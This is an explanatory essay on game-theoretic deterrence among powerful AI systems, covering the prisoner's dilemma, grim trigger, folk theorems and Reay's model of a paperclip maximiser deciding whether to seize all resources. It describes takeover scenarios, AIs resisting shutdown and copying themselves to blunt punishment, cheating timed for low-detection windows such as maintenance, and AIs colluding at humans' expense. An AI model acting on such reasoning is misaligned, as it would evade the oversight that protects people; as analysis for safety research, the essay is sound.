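# When the threat of punishment can make AI systems cooperate, even if they do not care whether humans survive

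## Defection, punishment and the paperclip maximiser

Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. AI safety researchers use it to work out how powerful AI systems would treat one another and humans if their goals conflicted. Part of this work concerns deterrence. An AI with no moral concern for anyone may still hold back from attacking its rivals if it expects to lose more than it would gain. If that reasoning holds, peace among AIs would not depend entirely on their having good values. Here, defecting means taking an advantage at the others' expense, and cooperating means keeping to the arrangement that benefits everyone. Among powerful AIs, defecting usually means a grab, in which one AI tries to seize the resources of all the others.

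### The one-shot dilemma

The standard model of the temptation to defect is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who in early 1950 persuaded two colleagues to play such a game a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners to explain the idea to an audience of psychologists. In the story, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each the same terms. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole, and if both stay silent, both serve a token sentence on a lesser charge. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both are worse off if they both confess than if they both stay silent.

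Numbers make the structure exact. In each cell below, the first figure is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, so A gains 2 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating, so A gains 1 by defecting. A does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same holds for B because the table is symmetric. Mutual defection is therefore the game's only equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing its own while the others keep theirs. Each player gets 1, although each would get 3 if both cooperated.

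For the argument to work, each player needs to know only its own payoffs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. An AI that cannot tell what a rival's goals are, or suspects the rival of lying about them, therefore reaches the same conclusion as one with perfect information.

The dilemma does not require selfishness either. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, a research agenda for the game theory of advanced AI agents, imagine two charitable funds, each with a final $10,000 to give away. Both funds value a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units, but each values a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3. If both give to the climate, each fund values the outcome at 40,000 units. If both clean streets, each values it at only 30,000, assuming that it places no value on the other town's streets. If one cleans its streets while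 the other gives to the climate, the first values the outcome at 50,000 and the second at 20,000. Each fund therefore does better by its own values if it cleans streets, whatever the other does, so both clean streets even though both would prefer that they had both given to the climate.

### A dilemma without sympathy

Human readers tend to misjudge the prisoners' story because they sympathise with the prisoners. Someone who would feel guilty about sending an accomplice to prison does not value sole defection at 5 and mutual cooperation at 3, so the table does not describe that person's choice. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, devised what he called the "true" prisoner's dilemma to remove this distortion. In it, four billion people have a fatal disease that only one substance can cure. Humans can produce the substance only by working with a visitor from another dimension, which values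 only paperclips and wants the substance to make them. Each side has one chance to seize extra supplies, but doing so destroys some of the stock.

| | The visitor cooperates | The visitor defects |
|---|---|---|
| Humans cooperate | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | 0 lives, 3 paperclips |
| Humans defect | 3 billion lives, 0 paperclips | 1 billion lives, 1 paperclip |

The figures differ from 5, 3, 1 and 0, but they are in the same order, and the order produces the dilemma. Sympathy gives neither side a reason to cooperate, since the visitor feels no pleasure at gaining paperclips or pain at losing them, and it cares as little about human deaths as we do about paperclips. Most people would think it right to defect, and so feel no shame, because a billion extra lives are at stake against two paperclips. Both sides therefore defect, as before, and end up with one billion lives and one paperclip,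 when cooperating would have given them two billion lives and two paperclips.

The story is designed to rule out not only sympathy but also, less obviously, every ordinary means of holding a partner to a bargain. The visitor cares only about paperclips in its own universe, which humans cannot reach, so humans can neither offer to make paperclips nor threaten to destroy them. The two sides have never met before and will never meet again. The case for deterrence among AIs rests on restoring one of those missing means.

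Some proposals for getting AI systems to cooperate do without punishment. One is that two players who reason in the same way should expect to make the same choice, and so should both cooperate. Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss this for AI agents that face copies or near-copies of themselves, which happens easily with software. Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether the reasoning is sound. Evidential decision theory favours cooperating, because it treats a player's own choice as evidence about the other's. Causal decision theory counts only what the choice causes, so it still favours defecting. Another proposal lets each program read the other's source code and cooperate only if the two are identical. Mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium, but any difference in the code ends the cooperation. An AI that wants paperclips and a rival that wants something else are unlikely to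 have identical code, and each may have good reason to hide its own.

### What a paperclip maximiser has to lose

The paperclip maximiser is older than Yudkowsky's story. Bostrom (2003) used it in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* to show that a superintelligent machine need not have humanlike motives. He wrote that if its makers made a mistake in setting its goal, it might turn first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. The paperclip maximiser stands for any capable agent indifferent to human survival. Paperclips were chosen deliberately because, according to the reference article *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), nobody is likely to build such a system, and the goal carries little emotional load, unlike curing cancer or winning wars.

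The example relies on the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) named in *The superintelligent will*. According to this thesis, with some caveats, more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Greater intelligence would therefore not by itself lead the maximiser to respect its rivals or pity humans.

An agent that is indifferent to others can still have reasons to protect itself. The computer scientist Omohundro (2008) argued that, without special precautions, a robot built to play chess would resist being switched off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would not need a survival instinct to do any of this. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, argued that a robot whose goal is good chess should try to stay on because it cannot play once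 someone has turned it off. Resources would also help it play, since it runs on computing power and could spend money on chess books and tutors. The same reasoning applies to an AI whose goal is to make paperclips. It would make no more paperclips if it were destroyed, and roughly half as many if it lost half its factories. A rival that can inflict either loss therefore has leverage over the maximiser, even though the maximiser cares nothing for the rival.

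The philosopher Gallow has disputed how far this generalises. Using decision theory, he considers an agent whose desires are selected at random, and concludes that we should not think it more likely than not to make choices that promote its own survival or its acquisition of resources. Critics have replied that his models leave out the relevant actions, those that put an agent in a better position to pursue its goals later. This dispute is about how many possible AIs resemble the maximiser. It does not affect conclusions about the maximiser itself, whose goal is open-ended by definition and whose future output depends on its continuing to exist. But Gallow's argument is a reason for caution in applying those conclusions to AIs with short-lived or narrow goals, since an AI that only wants to finish one task by Friday, for example, has little reason to fear retaliation after that.

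An AI's drive to protect itself makes deterrence possible, but it can also weaken deterrence. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) points out that an agent can guard against destruction by making copies of itself and spreading them out, so that losing any one copy matters less. If an agent has copies in fifty data centres, a rival that destroys one of them has punished it only slightly. The more successfully an AI protects itself, the less it has to fear if it defects and fails.

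### The size of the penalty and its probability

Suppose a defector suffers a penalty L with probability p, whatever the other player did. L is in the same units as the payoffs, which for a maximiser means paperclips. The penalty reduces the expected payoff from defecting by pL. Against a cooperator, defecting yields 5 − pL and cooperating yields 3, so cooperation is a best reply when pL is at least 2. Against a defector, defecting yields 1 − pL and cooperating yields 0, so cooperation is a best reply when pL is at least 1.

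Suppose L = 4 and p = 0.5, so that pL = 2. Against a cooperator, defection yields 5 − 2 = 3, the same as cooperation. Against a defector, it yields 1 − 2 = −1, which is worse than the 0 from cooperating. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, but only at the threshold, where each player is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. If p rises to 0.6, defecting against a cooperator yields an expected 2.6 instead of 3, and cooperation is strictly better whatever the other player does.

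A weaker penalty can let one player exploit the other. With L = 4 and p = 0.375, pL is 1.5. A player facing a cooperator does better to defect, getting 3.5 instead of 3, while a player facing a defector does better to cooperate, getting 0 instead of −0.5. If neither player randomises, the only stable outcomes are therefore those in which one defects and the other cooperates. Between AIs, this would look more like regular tribute than war, and the advantage would go to whichever AI could first convince its rivals that it would not back down. The original dilemma returns in full only when pL falls below 1.

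The seventeenth-century philosopher Hobbes set out the same requirement in *Leviathan*, where he held that people keep their agreements when some power threatens them with a punishment greater than the benefit they expect from breaking them. In *Part II* he added that a harm smaller than the gain from a crime is the crime's "price" rather than a punishment. Taken literally, the rule leaves out probability. A penalty of 3 exceeds the gain of 2 from defecting on a cooperator, but if defectors receive it only half the time, the expected penalty is 1.5 and defecting still leaves them better off.

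This arithmetic fits a paperclip maximiser better than it fits people. An agent that values only the expected number of paperclips treats an even chance of losing four as being as bad as the certain loss of two, and panic, pride or wishful thinking do not affect its judgement. Up to a point, a larger penalty can therefore make up for a lower chance of punishment, just as a legislator can try to make up for catching few offenders by setting harsher sentences. But an AI cannot lose more than all the paperclips it would otherwise have made, so once the penalty is total destruction, only a better chance of inflicting it can increase the deterrent.

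### Three situations that look alike

"Punishing defectors" can refer to quite different arrangements. The calculation above fits a one-shot game with an outside enforcer. The players meet once, and a third party stronger than both, such as a state with courts and police, imposes the penalty afterwards. The penalty can come later because the defector's gain does not stop the enforcer from acting. Hobbes thought agreements needed an enforcer of this kind. Where no common power exists, he wrote, any reasonable suspicion makes an agreement void, and whoever keeps his side first exposes himself to his enemies.

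A repeated game needs no enforcer, because the same players meet many times, remember what happened and can punish one another by withdrawing cooperation in later rounds. A player might answer a single defection by defecting for ever, which deters a partner that cares enough about the later rounds. Conitzer and Oesterheld call repetition perhaps the best-known route to cooperation, and many game theorists use it to explain ordinary human cooperation. They also point out that it cannot help in games that are played only once, such as a nuclear war.

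Punishment has neither of these supports when a single successful grab would end the game. If one AI seizes everything, the AIs that would have punished it no longer have the means, and there is no later round in which they could withhold anything from it. The others therefore have to punish it while the grab is under way. This makes p the chance that they detect and defeat the grab in time, rather than the chance that someone eventually catches the culprit.

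Being stopped halfway also changes the AI's calculation, because it never gets the prize, whereas a thief who pays a fine has had the use of the loot. Suppose a successful grab is worth 5, a failed one 0 and continued cooperation 3. If the others stop the grab with probability p, its expected value is 5(1 − p), so cooperation is a best reply when p is at least 0.4. Real stakes could be far more lopsided than 5 to 3. *Defect or Cooperate*, a 2018 essay by Douglas Reay, considers an AI that holds a tenth of the available computing resources and could try for the other nine-tenths, at the risk of ending with nothing.

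Hobbes discussed a version of the grab in his reply to a "fool", who grants that breaking an agreement may be called unjust but holds that it is not against reason when it pays, especially when the gain would put a man beyond the power of everyone else. Hobbes replied that a gamble that foreseeably tends to one's own destruction is unwise even if it turns out well. He also argued that nobody can survive without confederates, and that a man who thinks it reasonable to deceive them can remain among them only through their mistakes, which he cannot reasonably count on. As for seizing a throne by rebellion, Hobbes held that success cannot reasonably be expected, and that anyone who succeeds teaches others to try the same.

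These are good arguments among humans, but they rest on a premise that Hobbes stated two chapters earlier, that the weakest man is strong enough to kill the strongest, either by stealth or in league with others. The fool is wrong because this means he is never safe. An AI that could spread across thousands of machines, improve itself quickly and do without allies might be safe, and the fool's reasoning would then be correct for it. Bostrom thought it quite possible that the first superintelligence would have no rival and could kill off all other agents or block their attempts to interfere, which would leave nobody to punish it. The argument from deterrence therefore holds only if there are several AIs close enough in power that the rest together can beat any one of them.

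The single grab is the central case for powerful AIs because a mistake about deterrence there cannot be corrected. Such AIs would also have many smaller dealings, such as trading or sharing computing power, where the prospect of future dealings can sustain cooperation. But an AI's honesty in small matters is weak evidence that it would not attempt the grab, because honesty would be of no use to it afterwards.

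### Cooperation among AIs, and cooperation with humans

The question of whether AIs would cooperate with one another is easily confused with the question of whether humans would be parties to that cooperation or merely part of what the AIs divide among themselves.

AI systems can cooperate with one another without benefiting humans. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that people do not always want AI agents to cooperate, and give the example of pricing algorithms. Firms are supposed to compete, and algorithms that learn to keep prices up together are cooperating at customers' expense. Hobbes also left some parties out of his peace. He wrote that covenants with animals are impossible because animals do not understand our speech and can neither accept a right nor transfer one. Humans could understand an agreement with AI systems but might not be able to enforce it, and a party that cannot help stop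 or punish a defector adds nothing to the deterrent pL. A paperclip maximiser could therefore keep every agreement with its rivals and still take what humans need to live, unless those rivals or humans themselves deterred it from doing so.

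## How punishment sustains cooperation in repeated games

In a repeated game, the threat of losing future cooperation deters a player only if the future matters enough to it. Game theorists measure how much it matters with the discount factor, d, which is the value of a payoff in the next round as a fraction of the value of the same payoff now. If d is 0.9, ten paperclips in the next round are worth nine now, and ten in the round after that are worth 8.1. In people, discounting partly reflects impatience. A paperclip maximiser has no reason to be impatient, because it values a paperclip made next year as much as one made today, but it should still discount later rounds if they might never happen. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998) notes that d can also stand for the probability that the game continues. If that probability is always 0.9, the players can expect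 ten rounds on average, including the current one. An AI that can invest what it seizes should discount further. If its resources grow by half each round, a payoff now is worth one and a half times the same payoff a round later, so a discount factor of 0.9 falls to 0.6.

### The patience that grim trigger requires

The simplest punishing strategy is grim trigger. A player using it cooperates until somebody defects, and then defects for ever. Let R be the reward for mutual cooperation, T the temptation payoff from defecting on a cooperator, and V what a defector gets in each later round. Cooperating for ever is worth R + dR + d²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − d). Defecting now is worth T in this round and V in every round after it, or T + dV/(1 − d). Cooperation is therefore at least as good as defection if

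R/(1 − d) ≥ T + dV/(1 − d).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d and rearranging gives

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − V).

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, T is 5, R is 3 and V is 1, so the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham use the same payoffs in their lecture slides, *Discounted Repeated Games*, and then raise T to 10, which raises the threshold to 7/9. If d is the probability of another round, cooperation requires a game with an expected length of at least two rounds in the first case and four and a half in the second.

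A harsher punishment lowers the threshold. With T and R unchanged, the threshold falls to 0.4 if V is 0 and to 0.2 if V is −5. A player can hold a defector's payoff to 1 just by not cooperating, but holding it to −5 requires a way to do damage, such as wrecking factories. Harsher punishments also have quickly diminishing returns. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 requires a V of −15, and lowering it to 0.05 requires −35. The threshold never reaches 0, because punishment in later rounds can't deter an AI that places no value on them.

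In *The Effect of Punishment and Reward on Cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Kangas (2023) studied a large population where some players use a simple retaliating strategy and the rest always defect. Cooperation spreads only if the share of cooperators starts above a tipping point. Heavier penalties for defectors lower the tipping point, but with sharply diminishing returns and never to zero.

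When players have different discount factors, as in *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (Maor, 2010), grim trigger is an equilibrium only if every player's discount factor is above the threshold. Suppose one AI has a discount factor of 0.95, and its partner has one of 0.4 because it expects its developer to replace it soon. With V at 1, the partner will defect at once. If the first AI knows this, it should defect too, however much it values the future. If it does not know its partner's discount factor, it has to guess, and an AI that expects to be replaced has a strong reason to hide this.

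### When a defection goes unnoticed

The threshold above assumes that punishment follows every defection. Suppose instead that the others detect a defection only with probability q, and that if they miss it they carry on cooperating. One defection gains T − R at once. With probability q it then costs R − V in every later round, and those losses are worth d(R − V)/(1 − d) today. Cooperation therefore needs

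(1 − d)(T − R) ≤ d·q·(R − V).

When d is 0.9 and V is 1, the left side is 0.2 and the right side is 1.8q, so q must be at least about 0.11. An AI that plans to keep defecting until someone catches it faces the same condition, because each further defection brings the same gain and risk. The table gives the lowest detection probability that sustains cooperation when T is 5 and R is 3.

| Discount factor | V = 1 | V = 0 | V = −5 |
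|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

A one-in-nine chance of detection is enough to deter a patient player from defecting, because a player that is caught loses a long and profitable future. A grab that ends the game is much harder to deter. With similar payoffs, the other players had to stop it at least 40% of the time.

These low values of q fit cheating whose harm is spread across many parties, such as secretly using more than one's share of a common data centre. In a two-player game, the victim of a defection gets 0 instead of 3 and would normally notice. The calculation also treats q as fixed, but a capable AI could wait until detection is less likely. If the others would catch 30% of defections on most days but only 5% during maintenance, an AI with a discount factor of 0.9 would cooperate on most days and cheat during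 maintenance. To deter it, the detection probability has to exceed 0.11 at the defector's best opportunity, not just on average.

Slow detection has a similar effect to unreliable detection. If the others always catch a defector but take n rounds to do it, the defector collects T for n rounds before the punishment starts, and the condition becomes dⁿ ≥ (T − R)/(T − V). With V = 1, a delay of five rounds raises the required discount factor from 0.5 to about 0.87.

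### When cooperation looks like defection

False alarms can end cooperation between players who both want it to continue. Suppose each player has a 1% chance per round of mistaking the other's cooperation for defection. If both use grim trigger, the chance that one of them will start defecting forever is about 2% per round. Cooperation then lasts about 50 rounds on average, and only about 13% of pairs are still cooperating after 100. According to doc.surf's *Grim trigger*, an informal wiki article, the strategy does poorly in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma even without errors, and worse with them.

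Tit-for-tat is more forgiving than grim trigger. A player using it cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that it is famous for its success in tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. But errors hurt it too. If A wrongly believes that B has defected, A defects in the next round while B cooperates. B then copies A's defection while A copies B's cooperation, and they keep alternating in this way. Each averages 2.5 a round instead of 3 until another error changes the pattern, sometimes for the worse. In the long run, two tit-for-tat players who make independent errors at the same rate average 2.25 each, however rare the errors are, while two grim-trigger players eventually drop to 1 and stay there.

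A player can break the cycle by occasionally overlooking an apparent defection. If it does so too often, however, its partner gains by defecting. Suppose a very patient partner is considering a single defection, which would gain it 2 now. If the other player retaliates in the next round, the partner gets 0 instead of 3, and cooperation then resumes. If the other player forgives with probability g, the partner's expected loss is 3(1 − g), which is less than the gain of 2 when g is more than one third. A player that overlooks more than a third of apparent defections therefore gives its partner a reason to defect.

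Short punishments also limit the damage. Suppose both players respond to any defection by defecting for a fixed number of rounds and then cooperating again. Each round of punishment lowers the defector's payoff by 2. With d at 0.9, the present value of that loss is 1.8 for one round, slightly too little to cancel a gain of 2, but 3.42 for two rounds. If a shared record wrongly shows a defection in 2% of rounds, players using two-round punishments average about 2.92 per round. Both players must trust the same record, because if only one thinks there has been a defection, the other sees the punishment as an unprovoked attack.

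### Threats that the punisher would carry out

A threat deters only if the other side expects the threatener to carry it out, and punishing often leaves the punisher worse off. Game theorists therefore look for strategies that are still an equilibrium after any history of play, including one in which somebody has just defected. They call such an equilibrium subgame perfect. Grim trigger is subgame perfect when players are patient enough, because defecting is the best reply to someone who will defect for ever, but Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that tit-for-tat is not.

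Suppose both players use tit-for-tat and one of them has just defected. If the victim retaliates, its payoffs alternate between 5 and 0, starting with 5, which is worth 5/(1 − d²). If it lets the defection pass, both players go back to getting 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − d). With d at 0.9, retaliating is worth about 26 and letting it pass is worth 30. The victim prefers to let it pass whenever d is above two thirds. Below two thirds it prefers to retaliate, but it would also have preferred to defect first, because that gives the same sequence of payoffs. So a player patient enough not to defect first is also too patient to retaliate, and a partner that realises this can defect without being punished.

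Threats are harder to make credible when the punishment goes beyond refusing to cooperate. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, observe that punishers must face punishment if they fail to punish, and so must whoever punishes them, without end. They construct a game in which punishing hurts the punisher more than the target. To make the punisher go through with it, the other player has to threaten a longer punishment, and then a still longer one to make that threat credible. This escalation fails because players who discount the future care little about punishments far ahead.

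Two players can sustain cooperation by threatening a short period of mutual punishment. After any defection, each player hurts the other as much as possible for a fixed number of rounds, and then both return to cooperating. If either player holds back during the punishment, it starts again. Both do badly while it lasts, but each has a reason to carry it out because holding back would delay the return to cooperation.

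For example, suppose we extend the prisoner's dilemma so that either player can add a strike to its move in any round. A strike lowers the striker's payoff by 1 and the victim's by 6. If both players defect and strike, each gets 1 − 1 − 6 = −6. A victim that defects without striking back gets −5. The players agree to respond to any defection with one round in which both defect and strike, and then to cooperate again.

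- A player who defects on a cooperator gains 2 now and gets −6 instead of 3 in the next round. The loss of 9 is enough to deter it if 9d is at least 2, so d must be at least 0.22.
- A player who defects but does not strike in the punishment round saves 1 now and faces another punishment round instead of a return to cooperation. That also costs it 9, so it goes through with the strike if d is at least 0.11.

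Both conditions hold when d is at least 0.22. Without the strike, no strategies can sustain mutual cooperation in every round unless d is at least 0.5. On its own, the threat to strike would not be credible, because striking after a defection only lowers the striker's payoff further. It becomes credible because cooperation resumes only after both players have struck.

With three or more players, Fudenberg and Maskin reward those who punish. The others punish the defector for long enough to wipe out its gain, and afterwards each punisher receives slightly more than before. This works only if the players can reward one without equally rewarding the rest. In one of their examples, three players always receive identical payoffs, so nobody can punish a defector without suffering exactly as much, and the theorem fails. The same would be true of several copies of one paperclip maximiser, all counting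 the same paperclips, although they would have no conflict to settle. Rival AIs with different goals could reward and punish one another separately, but it would be harder to get one of them to stop another's grab, because the punisher may not survive to receive its reward.

### What the folk theorem allows

These constructions are examples of what economists call folk theorems, because game theorists widely knew the basic idea before anyone published it. James Friedman proved an important version in 1971. If an outcome gives every player more than an equilibrium of the single round would, sufficiently patient players can sustain it by threatening to play that equilibrium forever if anyone deviates. In the prisoner's dilemma, that equilibrium is mutual defection, so Friedman's strategy is grim trigger.

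Fudenberg and Maskin's version covers more outcomes because it allows harsher punishments. A player's reservation value is the lowest payoff that the other players can hold it to when it does its best to resist. In a game between two sufficiently patient players, any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than its reservation value can be an equilibrium. With three or more players, the theorem also requires that their payoffs can vary independently. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, each player's reservation value is 1, the payoff from mutual defection, but adding the strike lowers it to −5.

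The theorem also allows unequal arrangements. Suppose A and B cooperate in odd rounds, and in even rounds A defects while B cooperates. A averages 4 and B averages 1.5. Both do better than under mutual defection, so B will accept this if both are patient enough. With grim trigger as the threat, a discount factor of about 0.85 is sufficient. The theorem therefore supports the claim that patient AIs could cooperate, but gives no reason to expect them to do so on equal terms. A player facing a vast number of equilibria has to work out which one to play, which Conitzer and Oesterheld call the problem of equilibrium selection.

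Cooperation can disappear abruptly. In a model by Moon and Conitzer, players interact on a social network, and news of a defection can spread from the victim to others, who may then defect on the culprit too. This makes defecting less attractive. But as the model's parameters changed gradually, the largest group that could sustain cooperation went suddenly from everyone to no one. A similar jump occurs with two players in Fudenberg and Maskin's version of the prisoner's dilemma, where constant defection is the only equilibrium when the discount factor d is below one half, and many others appear at exactly one half. A group of AIs might therefore cooperate reliably for years and then stop after a small change in how long each expects to keep dealing with the others.

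### A known last round

Punishment can sustain cooperation only if there is always a later round, or at least a good chance of one. Suppose two players know that they will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly ten times. In the tenth round, no later round remains in which to punish defection, so both defect. In the ninth, both know that the other will defect in the tenth whatever happens now, so neither gains by cooperating and both defect again. The same reasoning applies to the eighth round and every round before it. Game theorists call this backward induction. In the prisoner's dilemma, it leads to defection in every round, however many rounds there are, as long as both players know the number.

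Punishment can sustain cooperation in some games that end. Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved a folk theorem for such games. The important condition, as they restated it in 1998, is that the single round has more than one equilibrium and each player prefers one of them to another. The players can then reward or punish each other through their choice of equilibrium in the final rounds. Suppose that, besides cooperating and defecting, each player can blockade the other.

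| | B cooperates | B defects | B blockades |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | −3, 0 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | −3, 0 |
| A blockades | 0, −3 | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and so is mutual blockade, since a player that lifts its blockade while the other maintains one falls from −2 to −3. Suppose the players meet twice, with both rounds counting equally. They agree to cooperate in the first round and defect in the second, but to blockade each other in the second if either defects in the first. A player that keeps the agreement gets 3 + 1 = 4, while one that defects in the first round gets 5 − 2 = 3. The threat is credible even though the second round is the last, because each player's best response to a blockade is a blockade.

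In a long game, such an ending needs to be only harsh enough to deter defection in the last few rounds, because players can deter earlier defections with punishments inside the game itself. Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, later relaxed the condition. Only one player needs to have two different equilibrium payoffs in a single round, provided that the prospect of rewarding or punishing that player makes it possible to reward or punish a second, and so on until every player has something to lose.

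Doubt about the other player can also keep cooperation going. Fudenberg and Maskin suppose a small probability that a player is "crazy", meaning that it will use grim trigger whether or not this is in its interest. Suppose this probability is 1% for each of two players, and neither discounts the future. With v rounds left, a sane player that defects gets at most 5 now and 1 in each remaining round, which is v + 4. If it uses grim trigger instead, it gets 3v when its partner is crazy and at worst v − 1 when its partner is sane. Grim trigger has the higher expected payoff when v is at least 250, so a game of 1,000 rounds has an equilibrium in which even sane players cooperate for at least the first 750. Benoît and Krishna showed in 1998 that the doubt only has to be about behaviour near the end, and suggested that "senility" might be a better word for it than irrationality. An AI has the same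 reason to cooperate if it cannot rule out that a rival's developers built the rival to retaliate even against its own interest.

Cooperation can unravel even in a game without a last round. Benoît and Krishna give the example of an endless prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 0, and the discount factor falls gradually towards one half. If defecting on a cooperator yields 5, the players never cooperate, however slowly the discount factor falls. The grim-trigger threshold is then (5 − 2)/5 = 0.6, so the discount factor eventually becomes too low to sustain cooperation, and backward induction from that point rules out cooperation in earlier rounds too. If defecting yields 4, the players can cooperate, because the threshold is 2/4 = 0.5 and the discount factor always stays above it. For AIs, a foreseeable date on which one of them becomes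 able to seize everything could have the effect of a last round, even if nobody had planned to stop dealing with the others.

### Whether the power to do harm helps

The folk theorem also gives a reason to distrust punishment. Jessica Taylor, writing as jessicata (2023), argues through a dialogue in *Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems* that adding an option to punish, when using it also hurts the punisher, makes worse equilibria possible without adding better ones. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma already gives each player more than its reservation value, the lowest payoff the others can force on it, so patient players can sustain cooperation just by threatening to withdraw it. The punishment option only lowers the reservation value, and in each equilibrium it adds, at least one player gets less than its old reservation value.

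The dialogue describes a prison with 100 inmates, each of whom sets a dial between 30 and 100. The temperature in Celsius is the average of the dials, and everyone would be better off if they all chose 30. Yet the inmates can be stuck at 99. The rule is that everyone chooses 99, and if anyone chooses less, everyone chooses 100 in the next round. An inmate who turns the dial down to 30 lowers the temperature by 0.69 degrees, to 98.31, for one round, but raises it by 1 degree, to 100, in the next. A discount factor of 0.7 is enough to make inmates follow the rule, even in the punishment round, so they don't need infinite patience.

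A commenter under *Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems* objected that the nastiness in game theory comes from players who gain by hurting others, and that nobody in the prison gains. A reply, *Milder temperature makes a hell stable*, argues that the equilibrium is not robust. Two inmates acting together can break it. If they leave their dials at 30, the temperature is 98.6 even with the other 98 dials at 100, which is better for them than 99. The 99-degree outcome is still an equilibrium, because an equilibrium only has to withstand one player changing its strategy at a time. An equilibrium at 80 degrees would be harder to break, because 29 inmates would have to act together.

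Taylor's argument is correct for players who are patient enough to cooperate without the extra punishment, but it fails for less patient players. Players with discount factors between 0.22 and 0.5 can sustain mutual cooperation in every round only in the game with strikes, so for them the power to do harm adds a good equilibrium.

The same strikes also make extortion possible, and this time one player gains. Suppose A defects in every round and B cooperates in every round, so A gets 5 and B gets 0. Without strikes, this cannot last however patient the players are, because B can always secure 1 by defecting. With strikes, if B defects, it gains 1 now but then gets −6 in a round of mutual strikes. B therefore keeps cooperating if d is at least one sixth, or about 0.17, which is less patience than fair cooperation needs.

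The balance is worse for B if only A can strike. A can then force B to give it tribute permanently if both discount factors are at least 0.2. Equal cooperation still requires A's discount factor to be at least 0.5, because B can punish A only by ceasing to cooperate. Humans dealing repeatedly with much stronger AIs could be in B's position.

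## The case that a paperclip maximiser would cooperate with rival AIs

An AI that succeeds in seizing everything leaves its rivals no later round in which to punish it, so it need not fear the threats that keep trading partners honest in a repeated game. The risk that the attempt will fail can still deter it. Douglas Reay bases his case for cooperation on that risk in *Defect or Cooperate*, published in March 2018 as part of an eight-part series on designing friendly AI. He argues that if punishment is likely enough, even "some types" of paperclip maximiser that care nothing for human survival will cooperate with other AIs, but only until their escape from Earth's gravity is assured.

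Reay's example, an AI called Clippy, counts a paperclip only if it fits a definition that includes weighing between 5 grams and 5 kilograms. Clippy measures success in paperclip years, so one paperclip that lasts twelve months counts the same as two that last six months each. It gives slightly more weight to earlier years. It must not alter its own values, and otherwise always picks the action it expects to produce the most weighted paperclip years. It shares the internet with nine other AIs, including Toothy, which wants toothbrushes, and Friendly, which wants to be nice to humanity.

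### Clippy's choice

The ten AIs are about equally powerful, and each controls a tenth of the resources. Clippy can try to seize the other nine tenths. It succeeds with probability F, and if it fails it ends up with nothing. If it cooperates instead, it keeps its tenth as long as no other AI successfully seizes everything. G is the probability that none does. If one does, Clippy gets nothing.

If W is the value of everything, cooperating is worth G × 0.1 × W and grabbing is worth F × W. Clippy therefore cooperates if G is at least 10F.

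W cancels out, which is surprising because it is so large. Reay puts the possible yield at 10²⁰ weighted paperclip years from the Earth's crust, 10³⁰ from the solar system and 10⁴⁰ from the Milky Way. A larger W makes a successful grab more valuable, but it also increases, in the same proportion, the value of the tenth of the Milky Way that Clippy forfeits if the grab fails.

The size of the prize does matter if cooperating and attacking lead to different prizes. Suppose Clippy believed that cooperating would confine it to a tenth of the Earth's crust, while a successful attack would open up the whole galaxy. It would then be choosing between 10¹⁹ and a chance of 10⁴⁰, and would attack at almost any odds. Reay's argument therefore works only if the cooperating AIs can also reach the stars, so he gives them the common project of leaving Earth, after which they can head for different stars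 and each pursue its own goal.

The value of F depends on the stopping rate, which is the chance that the others detect and destroy a defector in time. Reay calls this rate "posse efficiency" and considers three cases. The last two columns give the value of each option as a fraction of everything.

| Stopping rate | F | G | Cooperating | Grabbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.099 | 0.01 |
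| 90% | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.50 |

At 99%, cooperating is worth almost ten times as much as grabbing. At 90%, grabbing is slightly better, and Reay describes this case as just past the break-even point. At 50%, he expects every AI whose values permit an attack to launch one immediately.

In each case Reay sets G equal to the stopping rate, s. F is then 1 − s, and the two options are equally good when s = 10(1 − s), which gives a stopping rate of 10/11, or about 90.9%.

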